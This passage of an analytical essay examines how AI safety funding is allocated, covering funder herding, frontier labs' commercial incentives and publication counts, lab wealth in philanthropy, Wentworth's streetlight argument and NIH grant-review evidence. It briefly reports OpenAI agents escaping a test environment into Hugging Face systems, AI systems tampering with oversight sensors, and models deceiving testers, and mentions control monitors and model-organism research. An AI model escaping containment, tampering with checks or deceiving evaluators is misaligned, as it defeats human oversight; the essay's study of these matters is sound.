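A recent shift in the field shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart. In April 2026 Kairos argued that AI safety's biggest shortage was no longer researchers but generalists, the people who run projects and organisations. It reports that MATS then launched a track for founders and fieldbuilders, other groups tried new programmes, and many people began moving out of research. Kairos also credits its funder, Coefficient Giving, with substantially shaping its plans. On this account, the field appears to be following a leader.

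But in interviews in late 2025, months before Kairos made its argument, MATS had already found growing demand for people who manage projects and support researchers. Kairos may have prompted the new track, or MATS might have created it anyway. Probably both organisations were responding to a real shortage, and the public argument led MATS to act sooner.

The order in which funders enter an area is most informative if we know what else happened at the time. If several enter just after an important result, they are probably responding to the result. If they enter just after a famous funder does, and nobody has learned anything new about the work, they are more likely to be copying that funder. Even this isn't conclusive, because a big grant can make a project practical for others to support. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was backing technical research while Coefficient Giving was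 still slow to expand there, so at least one smaller funder hasn't simply waited for the biggest one.

Funders' stated reasons can also help show whether they follow one another. A grantmaker who investigated a project independently should be able to name particular strengths and weaknesses, some of which should differ from another investigator's. But people can invent reasons after making a choice, so notes they wrote before learning what others thought are much better evidence.

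People's reactions to bad news can distinguish a cascade from agreement based on good evidence or career pressure. Cascades are fragile because many people may be relying on only one or two pieces of evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that public evidence slightly weaker than one person's private evidence can be enough to break a cascade. If funders abandoned a research area after one mildly disappointing paper, they probably had little evidence for it, because people with strong evidence would change their minds only a little.

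Career pressure can instead keep researchers in an area even after very bad news, because their jobs, mentors and reputations are there. A stable field therefore isn't necessarily well informed. Agent foundations has nearly disappeared from safety papers, but this is weak evidence about whether researchers follow one another, since large language models could just as easily have drawn away well-informed researchers as ones copying their peers.

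Another way to check for copying is to compare separate communities that have the same evidence. Tonsillectomy was once six times as common in New England as in Sweden, and Bikhchandani and colleagues treat such differences as a possible sign that doctors were copying their colleagues. In AI safety, most conference papers come from outside the usual network of funders and safety organisations. If those outsiders choose the same topics as people inside it, copying within the network can't be the whole explanation. This check only helps compare topics within technical research, because hardly any machine-learning researchers would have considered working on a treaty instead.

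Funders could test for copying directly. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest not telling a second doctor what the first one thought, and Banerjee shows that a group may do better if its first few members can't see each other's choices. A fund could hide the names of an applicant's other backers on a random half of its applications until evaluators had scored them. If applications with famous backers scored higher when the names were visible, the difference would measure how much evaluators deferred to those backers. Evaluators could still see the names before deciding on amounts, because they need to know how much money a project already has.

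## What frontier labs have reason to fund

Jobs at frontier labs, like copying, could draw researchers to alignment research whether or not it works. Many alignment researchers work at these labs, which sell the systems they study. A lab might fund alignment because it expects the work to prevent a catastrophe, because the work makes a better chatbot, or both. To an outsider, the budget would look much the same in each case.

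### Reputation, regulation and usefulness

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) considers three commercial incentives for labs to do particular kinds of safety research. A good reputation for safety makes it easier for a company to attract customers and skilled staff. Regulation gives companies a reason to research whatever they need to comply with the law, such as ways to explain an AI system's decisions. And some safety research makes products more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Researchers developed it as a safety technique, but it also made models much better at doing what users ask.

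The researchers then found 80 safety papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024, and put each in one category. Human feedback accounted for 39% of them, interpretability for 24%, robustness for 13% and safety evaluations for 11%. Only one paper (1%) was about model organisms of misalignment, which are AI systems that researchers deliberately train to have a dangerous trait, such as deceptiveness, so that they can study it and test remedies. No paper was mainly about control or about multi-agent safety, which deals with the dangers of AI systems interacting.

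These counts are now mainly of historical interest, and some are so small that a second paper on model organisms would have doubled that area's share. They also exclude work that labs don't publish. This omission probably matters most for robustness, because publishing a defence can help attackers defeat it.

Human feedback fits the commercial explanation very well because it helps with all three incentives. Delaney and colleagues expected labs to favour methods that were ready to use over more speculative ones such as debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Incentives common to all labs don't fully explain interpretability, the second-largest area in 2024. It could help a company satisfy regulators or design better models, but few customers would notice it. Anthropic wrote 12 of the interpretability papers, well over half, which the researchers suggest may reflect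 the company's values and history.

### How the forecasts turned out

Delaney and colleagues expected three neglected areas to stay neglected at labs: model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design.

Companies had the worst incentives to work on model organisms. News that a company had built a deceptive AI on purpose could alarm the public, and the results could encourage regulators. The results could also hurt the company in court, because negligence is easier to prove if a company knew its product might be dangerous. The researchers thought Anthropic, whose staff had pioneered the method, might be an exception.

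The exception was too narrow, because labs other than Anthropic clearly haven't avoided research on model organisms. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, reports that mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer projects on model organisms through MATS. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team counted the discovery of models' secret goals among its field's successes. Researchers usually test methods for finding such goals on models that they have trained to hide something, so this is partly model-organism work. OpenAI has published research on training AI agents to report their own misbehaviour. These examples don't show how many papers each lab has written on the subject.

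The forecast for multi-agent safety was partly wrong. According to Manifund, Google DeepMind joined Schmidt Sciences and three other funders in a call for research that offered up to $10 million and closed in August 2026. The money is for outside researchers, and the funders had not announced any winners by 1 November. Delaney and colleagues had already noted that DeepMind did relevant work that their search missed, so a count of zero probably overstates how neglected the area was in 2024.

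As expected, the large sums for safety by design have come from outside the frontier labs. This approach means replacing today's machine learning with something safer from the start, such as a system that comes with a mathematical proof of its behaviour. A British government agency put £59 million into a programme on mathematically guaranteed safety. The labs' main safety plans, as the Future of Life Institute summarises them, are about testing, monitoring and understanding the kind of model they already sell, though Google DeepMind's fund for outside researchers does list "robust safety guarantees" as a priority.

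MIRI, which has no products to sell, moved away from agent foundations, a branch of safety by design, because its staff became pessimistic about getting results in time. Labs may have neglected safety by design for the same reason, rather than because it is unprofitable.

Delaney and colleagues also expected labs to take up control if outside researchers showed it was promising. That seems to have happened. Redwood Research did much of the early work, and OpenAI now uses an AI model to monitor the coding agents its staff use for actions that go against a user's intentions.

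The wrong prediction about model organisms is the most informative result, because the incentives against this research were so clear. One explanation is that people at labs wanted to know whether their models could become deceptive, and did the research even though it might embarrass them. Another is that the incentives changed. AI agents now do long tasks for paying customers, and a company loses business if its agents cheat or disobey, so research on misbehaviour has become more useful commercially. Both explanations are plausible, but anyone who relies on the second should say in advance which research the new incentives would discourage, as Delaney and colleagues did for the old ones. Otherwise they could use incentives to explain any budget.

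### What labs publish and whom they employ

The Future of Life Institute also counted papers that could plausibly help to avert large-scale harm from AI.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

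Commercial incentives alone don't easily explain the differences between companies. Meta, xAI and Mistral also want customers, skilled staff and useful products. Meta was much richer than Anthropic for most of this period, but it published 9 of these papers to Anthropic's 46. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were also the three companies whose founders had named reducing the dangers of AI as an important motive. Their lead in AI may explain part of the gap, because a company with the most capable models has more dangerous behaviour to study.

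The list has weaknesses. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, compiled it up to July 2025 and the institute's staff then extended it, so a change in judgement about what to include could look like a change in output. The institute also isn't neutral, since it organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. The list counts a paper that took a team a year the same as one that took a month.

A count of papers also doesn't show what share of a lab's effort goes to safety. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) provides one estimate. It draws on 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors at five companies (the three labs, Meta and Microsoft) or six American universities. About 15% of the companies' papers (383 of 2,540) concerned safety or reliability, compared with about 12% of the universities' papers.

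Companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Only 4% of their papers dealt with high-stakes problems such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, or invented facts. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, since a company has little reason to publicise harm its product is causing, especially when people are suing over it. This is plausible, but universities had no products to protect, and their figure was only 6%. Academics usually can't see how people use a company's chatbot, so they may neglect the same subjects for lack of data.

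The study has gaps. An AI model sorted the papers by title and abstract. The main database contained nothing by Anthropic, so the researchers added papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, but not from Meta's. The study found that the companies' papers on generative AI had about 78 citations each, compared with 22 for the universities'. If other researchers are influenced by the papers they cite, labs' priorities could spread to researchers the labs don't pay.

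A newer estimate, Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, covers publications up to 2025. Finke had an AI model classify 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers by title alone. The share about safety fell at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. The search covered Anthropic's main research page but missed a separate site where the company publishes much of its alignment work, which may explain some of the fall. The institute's count shows Anthropic publishing more safety papers in 2025 than in 2024, but the share could still have fallen if its other output grew faster.

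Safety's share of a lab's publications can overstate its share of the lab's research. Labs rarely publish what makes their best models more capable, because competitors would use it, while most safety research is harmless to share. If a lab wrote 100 reports on capabilities and 20 on safety, then published 20 of the capabilities reports and all of the safety reports, safety would make up half of its publications but only a sixth of its research.

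Staff numbers would be better evidence, but labs mostly don't provide them. The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many full-time technical staff worked on safety research. Five companies responded, and only the Chinese company Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on the immediate safety of its products. OpenAI listed eight teams and projects without saying how many people each had. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that the safety staff of the leading companies might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. She called this estimate rough, and the total would depend heavily on whether it included people who stop a chatbot from swearing at customers as well as people who study whether it could escape human control.

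### Why a lab's budget says little about halting

A lab could benefit from successful alignment research in many ways, but a successful campaign to halt AI development would destroy most of its business. The lab could perhaps keep selling its existing models, but investors have paid for the better ones they expect later. An outsider should therefore expect a lab to spend almost nothing on such campaigns, whether or not they could work.

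A lab's budget is weak evidence about which strategies can work. Suppose a lab would spend nothing on halting 99% of the time if halting were viable and 99.9% of the time if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.999, or about 0.99, so someone who gave halting a 20% chance of being viable should lower it to 19.9%. The lab's spending on alignment is slightly more informative. Suppose it would fund that research 95% of the time if alignment were viable and 85% of the time otherwise. The ratio is then about 1.12, which would raise a 30% belief to 32%. These percentages are invented, but getting a large ratio from either budget would require an unusual view of how companies behave.

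The obvious reply is that labs aren't ordinary companies. Many of their leaders and staff worried about AI before the labs had products. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced within days of each other that they supported having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. Anthropic also gave up revenue over its concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, losing a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model.

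But the support for a pause came with demanding conditions. According to the Future of Life Institute, well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time on the same verifiable terms. No company offered to go first, and nobody defined what would start or end the pause.

Labs used to make firmer promises. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing if its models became more capable than its safety procedures could handle. Its 2026 policy commits it to delaying development only while it believes it has a significant lead. Google DeepMind first said in its safety framework that it "would" put development on hold in some circumstances, then that it "may". The latest versions contain no such commitment. Meta replaced an instruction to stop with one to develop the model with mitigations.

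This record is consistent with sincere motives. A lab that stops while its rivals continue loses money and influence and may hardly reduce the danger, so a sincere leader could reasonably abandon a promise to stop alone and ask for a joint halt instead. But a leader who only wanted good publicity could make the same request, expecting that the conditions for a joint halt would never be met.

Looking at what labs do to make a joint halt possible would help tell the two apart. A lab that wanted one would have reason to pay for the verification technology it depends on. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a prize of $5–20 million for starting inspections between frontier labs. The inspections are meant to catch security failures such as AI systems escaping from test environments, but a lab that won't let rivals check for those is unlikely to let them check whether it has stopped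 training. Substantial funding or access for verification or inspections would be much better evidence than another statement.

Some supporters of halting even regard labs' safety teams as a hindrance. One reader of Finke's post argued that the world would be slightly safer without these teams, because it would then be easier to lobby for shutting the labs down. That follows only if the teams' research is close to worthless, which is disputed. But if safety teams do make politicians less worried, alignment spending at labs could unintentionally reduce support for halting.

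### Lab wealth in philanthropy

In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a little-known nonprofit, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Much larger sums are now starting to move from the labs to philanthropy.

The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI and held shares in it worth about $130 billion in October 2025. It has promised $25 billion for health and "AI resilience", which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and effects on young people as well as the safety of AI models. So even if Manifund is right to expect $250 million from it in 2026, only part of that may go to alignment. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants.

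The foundation has a financial interest in how AI development goes. If a halt cut the value of its 2025 shareholding in half, the foundation would lose $65 billion, about 35 times what all the funders in Manifund's table expect to give in 2026. Its directors may well put its charitable mission first. But if the foundation never funds a campaign for a halt, that would be very weak evidence about whether a halt can work.

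Anthropic's founders and employees are the other big source. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that they and the OpenAI Foundation will together have about $370 billion for philanthropy if both companies go public as planned, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. If the donors spent 10% a year, they would give $37 billion, mostly to causes unrelated to AI. If a twentieth of that $37 billion went to AI safety, it would equal the 2026 total in Manifund's table, $1.85 billion.

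*Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving is a favourite of Anthropic's executives and may handle a lot of this money. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that it was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that he had basically no idea how much would come, because the donors are individuals. If most of these donors gave through the same adviser, or had learned what they know about AI from the same employer, their donations would reflect few independent judgements.

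These donors' financial interests will also change over time. An Anthropic employee whose wealth is all in company shares would become much poorer if governments halted AI development. Once she has sold the shares, she can fund a campaign for a halt without putting her own wealth at risk, though it might upset friends who still work there. Gifts that former employees make after selling their shares would therefore be better evidence of what they believe than gifts made before.

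Lab wealth could also affect the groups that investigate labs. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the software platform Hugging Face. OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to investigate, one of them Redwood Research. Redwood's money came from Coefficient Giving, and so mostly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's Facebook fortune. TNW points out that if the next donors' wealth is in AI shares, a fall in those shares would cut the budget for scrutinising AI just when it was most needed. That would be true if an accident caused the fall, but if the cause was slower AI progress, scrutiny would also be less urgent.

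Coefficient Giving has tried to limit its own conflicts of interest. On 22 October 2026, it announced a policy of giving away shares in AI and biosecurity companies. The shares go to the Against Malaria Foundation for now, but Coefficient Giving may choose other recipients later. The foundation says that Coefficient Giving expects the investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. Coefficient Giving also generally discourages its staff from joining the boards of organisations that it funds or might fund.

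The share policy removes the most direct conflict, but a weaker interest remains, since Coefficient Giving is a major funder of malaria prevention and would presumably want the charity's shares to rise in value. The policy also can't affect what donors own. If Anthropic employees give through Coefficient Giving while most of their wealth is still in Anthropic, the organisation will depend on people with a stake in the company, even though it has none itself.

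The Astralis Foundation avoids this problem by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees. It has well over a dozen donors, none of them dominant. Its priorities are international cooperation and building up AI safety and governance in Asia and Europe, so it is more political than most of the field. The people who set up Astralis chose both its priorities and its rule about donors, so this difference doesn't show that lab money draws other funders towards technical work, though it may. Astralis doesn't list halting AI development among its priorities either, so conflicts of interest are unlikely to be the only reason halting gets so little money.

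## Whether work that is easy to assess gets more than its share

Even a funder with no stake in an AI company and no wish to copy anyone has to judge proposals, and some are much easier to judge than others. A team can build a benchmark within a year and publish it with a paper and scores for a dozen models. A team that spends the year working out how a superintelligence might behave, or talking to legislators, may do just as much good but have little to show a funder. If a law later passes, many groups can claim some of the credit. Alignment produces a lot of work that outsiders can easily judge, which could explain part of its lead.

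### How legibility affects a grant decision

Suppose a grantmaker is considering benchmark projects and political campaigns. In each group 30% of the projects are good, all the good ones are equally valuable, and the rest achieve nothing. A benchmark picked at random therefore has the same expected value as a campaign picked at random. The only difference is that the grantmaker judges benchmarks correctly 80% of the time and campaigns 60% of the time. When the grantmaker likes a project, the chance that it is good is:

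- for a benchmark, (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 63%
- for a campaign, (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 39%

A funder who wants at least a 50% chance of success will fund some benchmarks but no campaigns, even though good campaigns are as common as good benchmarks. The funder hasn't made a mistake, because no campaign appears to meet that threshold on the information available.

A less demanding funder, who required only a 20% chance that a project was good, would do the opposite, backing every campaign and rejecting 62% of the benchmarks. Even a campaign that the grantmaker disliked would have a 22% chance of being good, while a benchmark that the grantmaker disliked would have only a 10% chance. So being easy to assess helps a project when funders are choosy but can hurt it when they are generous. If money for AI safety grows faster than the supply of good projects, work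 that is hard to assess should start to do better.

The grantmaker could judge campaigns more accurately by spending more staff time investigating them. Suppose judging a benchmark with 80% accuracy takes 10 hours, and judging a campaign that accurately takes 50. In 500 hours, the grantmaker could assess 50 benchmarks and correctly pick out about 12 good ones, or assess 10 campaigns and pick out two or three. Coefficient Giving is short of staff time, so it has a good reason to prefer proposals it can assess quickly.

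Grantmakers also have to justify their choices to colleagues and donors. If a project disappoints, a grantmaker can defend the decision more easily by pointing to three papers than to an argument that once seemed promising. This pressure is probably greatest at renewal, when somebody asks what the last grant paid for. Coefficient Giving may have reduced it by requiring only one approval besides the investigator's, because a grantmaker with an unusual opinion now has fewer people to persuade.

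### Wentworth's streetlight argument

In December 2024 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* that the field had come to favour easy problems over important ones. He starts with the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is there. Wentworth thinks most AI safety researchers are doing the same. He explains how this could have happened but doesn't try to prove that it did, and he refers readers elsewhere for the arguments about particular research areas.

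His main explanation is selection. Two new researchers, Alice and Bob, each get a short grant or a place on a training programme. Alice studies how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows even when people can't check its answers, a problem called eliciting latent knowledge. After a few months she understands why this is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate between AI systems. He gets some small, tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him.

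It is very hard to measure whether Bob has made humanity safer, but everyone can see that he has produced something. If the same thing happens across a whole field, most of the people who stay will be working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter. This can happen without anyone being lazy or dishonest. Wentworth accepts that, on this model, the easy problems could still be the right ones.

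Wentworth's second explanation is that newcomers avoid hard problems even before funders have judged them. Carol also studies eliciting latent knowledge. She realises that an AI system could tamper with the sensors that people use to check on it, in which case trial and error would fail because nobody would see the errors. She briefly wonders how to manage without trustworthy sensors, can't think where to start, and goes back to an easier question. Then she justifies the choice. She may decide that the easier work is still useful progress, or that it will help with near-term AI systems, which can solve the harder problems later. Wentworth thinks that if someone talked her out of one reason, she would quickly find another.

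The selection argument is the better of the two. It needs only the plausible assumption that funders and researchers can see output more easily than value. The argument about Carol is hard to test because under it any defence of easier work, even a correct one, counts as an excuse.

Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist and letting them form a community mostly separate from the existing field. He blames the present situation largely on recruitment through effective altruism clubs at universities. A reader familiar with the MATS fellowship replied that only about 20% of its recent participants were undergraduates and that student groups ranked low among the ways applicants had heard of it. This undermines his account of recruitment, but selection for visible output could affect experienced researchers too.

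### Replies to Wentworth

A later reviewer of the post thought that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting consists of correctly prioritising tractable work. Another reader had always sympathised with the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight, because that is the right place to look if the keys might be there and he has no chance of finding them in the dark.

Researchers also disagree about which problems are hard. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, listed 27 disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky's account of them. Someone who ignores every sign of failure could therefore spend ten years on the wrong problem. The reader who raised this guessed that persisting with doomed approaches had set the field back about as much as streetlighting had. On this view, Alice was right to give up when she did.

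In another reply, a reader compared alignment with the history of AI. Some researchers in language and computer vision used to argue that neural networks learned only surface patterns, so improving them brought nobody closer to real intelligence. That view became harder to defend as the networks improved. The reader thought interpretability could likewise be either the first step towards a solution or a dead end, and that nobody could tell yet.

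Wentworth largely agreed about interpretability. He thought it would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as much time as it seemed to have. This concession is important because it means some easy work may well get to the hard problems, but too slowly. If AI systems can do much of the research, as Resolution hopes, the field might not need that much time. Carol's excuse about near-term AI systems would then be a reasonable plan, as long as people could trust the systems' work.

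Wentworth's best counterargument is that people can usually fix a danger they see coming, so the dangers most likely to kill everyone are the ones that give little warning or feedback. He contrasts alignment with cancer research, where clinical trials eventually show which treatments work, no matter how much of the research is poor. Alignment has no equivalent trial for a system more capable than the people testing it.

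The discussion also included a little direct evidence that funding affects what people work on. One researcher said that junior people have an incentive to keep turning out papers for longer than they should, and that short grants had delayed his own decision to stop. Another reader wanted some MATS participants to have one or two years to explore without having to apply for a new grant every six months. These are only a few people who chose to comment, but they describe the same pressure as the story of Alice and Bob.

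### The 2024 grants

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* found that 68% of the $28 million it recorded in Open Philanthropy's 2024 technical grants went to evaluations and benchmarks. This could reflect a preference for work that is easy to assess, but most of the money was for what the analysis called "investment", work that might pay off later, such as training researchers or measuring what models can do, rather than "direct" research, which tries to make AI systems safer today. The analyst worried that the world would understand very well how dangerous systems emerge without being any better at preventing them.

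A member of the funder's technical safety staff replied that evaluations can lead to action, because people are more willing to pay for safeguards once they have seen what a model can do and how quickly models are improving. The staff member added that $28 million was slightly too low, because some approved grants were not on the website yet.

The count took only a few hours and contains some acknowledged errors. A bigger limitation, for judging whether being easy to assess helps work get funded, is that most of the evaluation grants came from one call for proposals. Open Philanthropy had therefore decided that it wanted benchmarks before it saw the applications. Its staff may have chosen the subject because the results would be easy to assess, but they may also have thought that the world urgently needed to know what AI agents could do.

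The figures for earlier years also fit the legibility explanation badly, so something else must have changed by 2024. Benchmarks were presumably about as easy to assess in 2022 as in 2024. But Open Philanthropy gave $62 million in 2022 to technical work other than evaluations, so evaluations would have had to receive about $130 million that year to reach a 68% share. That is nearly three times one estimate of the funder's entire AI safety spending in 2023.

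The next call, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), was much broader. It asked for research on subjects including model transparency, misbehaviour in language models and "trust from first principles". One of its two stated motivations was to find safety techniques that could scale to superintelligence. The concentration on benchmarks in 2024 therefore looks more like one year's project than a lasting preference.

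### Large grants for theory

If funders strongly preferred work that is easy to assess, the field should have few policy staff and little money for theory. In 2025 it had nearly as many non-technical staff as technical staff, even though a policy group's effects are usually hard to show. This counts only somewhat against a very strong preference, because policy staff also write reports and draft standards that outsiders can assess.

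The grants for theory in 2026 are harder to reconcile with a preference for work that is easy to assess. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant went to Resolution, which does a lot of theoretical work. In September the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, two months after winning a Fields Medal. Coefficient Giving approved the institute's first $10 million in 12 days. Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, reports that it will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty members to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester, to learn from and work with the people developing the most advanced models.

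The institute had no results to assess. Its first full semester begins in January 2027, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. Tsimerman says nobody yet has the right ideas for making a superintelligence safe. The institute will publish some of its work as lecture notes and blog posts when speed matters more than peer review. A funder who insisted on measurable output within a year would probably have turned it down.

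Tsimerman himself, however, is easy to assess. Anyone can see that a Fields medallist is good at mathematics, and that may have made up for his work being hard to assess. An unknown researcher like Alice with the same plan would probably have waited longer than 12 days for the money, and might never have got it.

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), another new theory group, also has famous founders. They include Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, computer science's best-known prize, and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety staff to help start the institute. RESI argues that testing can find failures but can't rule out important classes of problems. Its researchers want to define safety properties precisely and build systems whose guarantees they can analyse before deployment, as cryptographers do with encryption.

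Less famous researchers have at least one way into this kind of work, a MATS track for people with strong mathematics who want lasting conceptual progress instead of experimental results on today's models. Its subjects include agent foundations. The track and the new institutes together are fairly close to what Wentworth wanted, although he asked for physicists and got mostly mathematicians and cryptographers.

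Theory is also becoming easier to assess. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, describes how a Resolution researcher used AI agents to formalise the resolution of singularities, a theorem about replacing shapes that have sharp points or crossings with smooth ones. Resolution hopes to use the theorem to study why neural networks work well on data they weren't trained on. The researcher and the agents wrote a 112-page plan, and the agents then produced about 600,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The project took about a week and cost an estimated $135,000.

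A funder who can't follow the mathematics can still check whether the proof passes in Lean. The 2026 grants may be less of an exception than they seem, since funders gave more to theory as it became easier to check. Funders could also have given more because AI had made theory more productive, which is the reason Resolution gives. But Lean can't check whether a theorem matters for the safety of real AI systems, and that has always been the hardest part of judging this work.

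### Why quick feedback also helps the work

It is hard to tell whether work attracts funding because it is easy to assess or because it is likely to succeed, since the same quick feedback that reassures funders also helps researchers succeed. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) argues that basically all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, often through crude tricks and intuition, and that alignment will probably go the same way. If so, funders are right to favour testable research.

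To see how large the advantage could be, suppose that every new idea has a 2% chance of solving a problem. A team that can test one idea a month will test 60 in five years, and its chance of success is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%. A team that needs a year for each idea will test five, and its chance is about 10%.

The monthly tests are useful only if an idea that passes them would also work where it matters, which for alignment is on systems far more capable than today's. If there is a 50% chance of that, the fast team's real chance of success is 35%, still much better than the slow team's. If there is only a 5% chance, the fast team's falls to 3.5%, and the slow team has the better chance. The two teams are equal at about 14%, so someone could be quite pessimistic about today's tests and still prefer the fast team. Much of the dispute between Wentworth and his critics is over this probability.

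The 14% threshold is approximate. The calculation assumes that the slow team is certainly working on the right problem, which is generous to that team given how much theorists disagree about what the right problem is. It also assumes that the fast team's 60 ideas succeed or fail independently. If most are variations on one idea, they will tend to fail together, and the fast team's advantage will be smaller.

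The same reasoning applies to the choice between strategies. Treaty campaigners and supporters of reprogenetics wait much longer than most alignment researchers to learn whether their ideas work. Slow feedback makes both strategies harder to fund, but it also makes them harder to carry out well, because people take longer to discover their mistakes. Funders who give them less because feedback is slow are therefore responding partly to a real weakness.

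### How to tell the two apart

The most useful cases are those where the people doing the work can learn a lot but outsiders can see very little, or the reverse. A campaigner who meets officials in private may quickly learn which arguments persuade them, yet have nothing to publish. The 125 British parliamentarians who signed ControlAI's statement are easy to count, but the count doesn't show whether Britain would join a treaty. Funders would be responding to a real advantage if they paid for whichever activity taught campaigners more, but they would be favouring work just because it is easy to assess if they readily paid for signatures and refused to pay for private meetings that taught campaigners more.

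Prizes offer another test, because a medal makes a person easier for outsiders to judge without improving their ideas. Tsimerman was already working on the dangers of AI before his Fields Medal, and in 2025 he co-wrote a paper on ways AI could lead to the deaths of all or nearly all of humanity. Nobody outside Coefficient Giving can know whether it would have funded him as quickly without the medal. But comparing many researchers' funding shortly before and after they won prizes could show how much reputation matters, provided the prizes didn't also prompt them to ask for more money.

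A fund could test how the length of its grants affects which problems people work on. After choosing which applicants to fund, it would randomly assign half of them six months of money and the other half three years. If those with longer grants moved to harder problems, the need to show results quickly had probably been keeping people on easier ones. The experiment would not show whether the harder problems were worth the time.

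To find out whether quick feedback deserves funders' trust, researchers could rank several safety methods by how well they work on current models, predict that the ranking will hold for the next generation, and publish the prediction and a planned test before those models exist. If the ranking held up over several generations, the quick tests would be measuring something that lasts as models improve. If it kept changing, funders would have much less reason to pay for high scores on current models. Even a long run of successes wouldn't fully answer Wentworth, because he expects the tests to fail once AI systems are capable enough to deceive the people running them.

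## Whether past allocations predicted results

Funders can copy one another, depend on one rich donor and favour work that is easy to assess, and still choose well. If money has usually gone to work that later succeeded, its present distribution deserves more trust. AI safety is too young to have much of a record, but medical research has a long one.

### How well grant reviewers predict success

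Panels of scientists score grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Each application gets a percentile score from 0 (best) to 100, and the NIH generally funds applications in order of score until the money runs out. In 2015, two economists tested whether these scores predicted the results of 137,215 grants that the NIH had funded between 1980 and 2008. For each grant, they counted the papers published within five years that acknowledged it, the citations those papers had received by 2013, and the patents that drew on the work.

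They left out rejected applications because a funded team would probably publish more than an equally good team without funding, which would make the panel seem good at choosing proposals even if it wasn't. They also compared each grant only with others that the same panel had scored in the same year, and adjusted for the applicant's earlier papers, citations, grants, experience and university. Any remaining link between scores and results should come mostly from what reviewers saw in the proposal rather than from the applicant's CV.

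A score about 10 points worse was associated with 7% fewer papers, 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents. The difference was largest among the most-cited 0.1% of papers, at 22% fewer, so the panels don't seem to have been avoiding ambitious work. The economist Lars Lefgren said reviewers "do on average have a clue" in Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*.

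NIH staff also made exceptions for applications with scores worse than 50, which received about 1% of the grants. These projects did better than their scores suggested. That is mildly encouraging for funders such as Coefficient Giving, where one or two people can approve a grant, though staff who rarely overrule a panel probably do so only when they have an unusually good reason.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reached a much gloomier conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Among these, the score explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. In a random pair of grants, one from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score about 54% of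 the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of 0, 334 produced no citations.

The two results are compatible. In the reanalysis, a score 10 points higher went with almost 100 fewer citations, which is a lot when the median grant had 128. But individual grants varied so much that the scores were nearly useless for choosing between any two of them. Within this range, learning that a grant scored in the better half would raise the probability that it lands in the more-cited half from 50% to only 52% or 53%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.1.

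Choosing between AI safety strategies could be easier or harder than choosing between grant proposals. All the proposals in the reanalysis had already impressed a panel, and Fang and colleagues accept that reviewers can tell a sound application from a seriously flawed one. If alignment and halting differ much more in viability than two good grant proposals do, funders have a better chance of noticing the difference. But the choice could also be harder, because NIH reviewers compare proposals within a single subject, using methods with a long history, and aren't asked whether a laboratory will do more good than a treaty.

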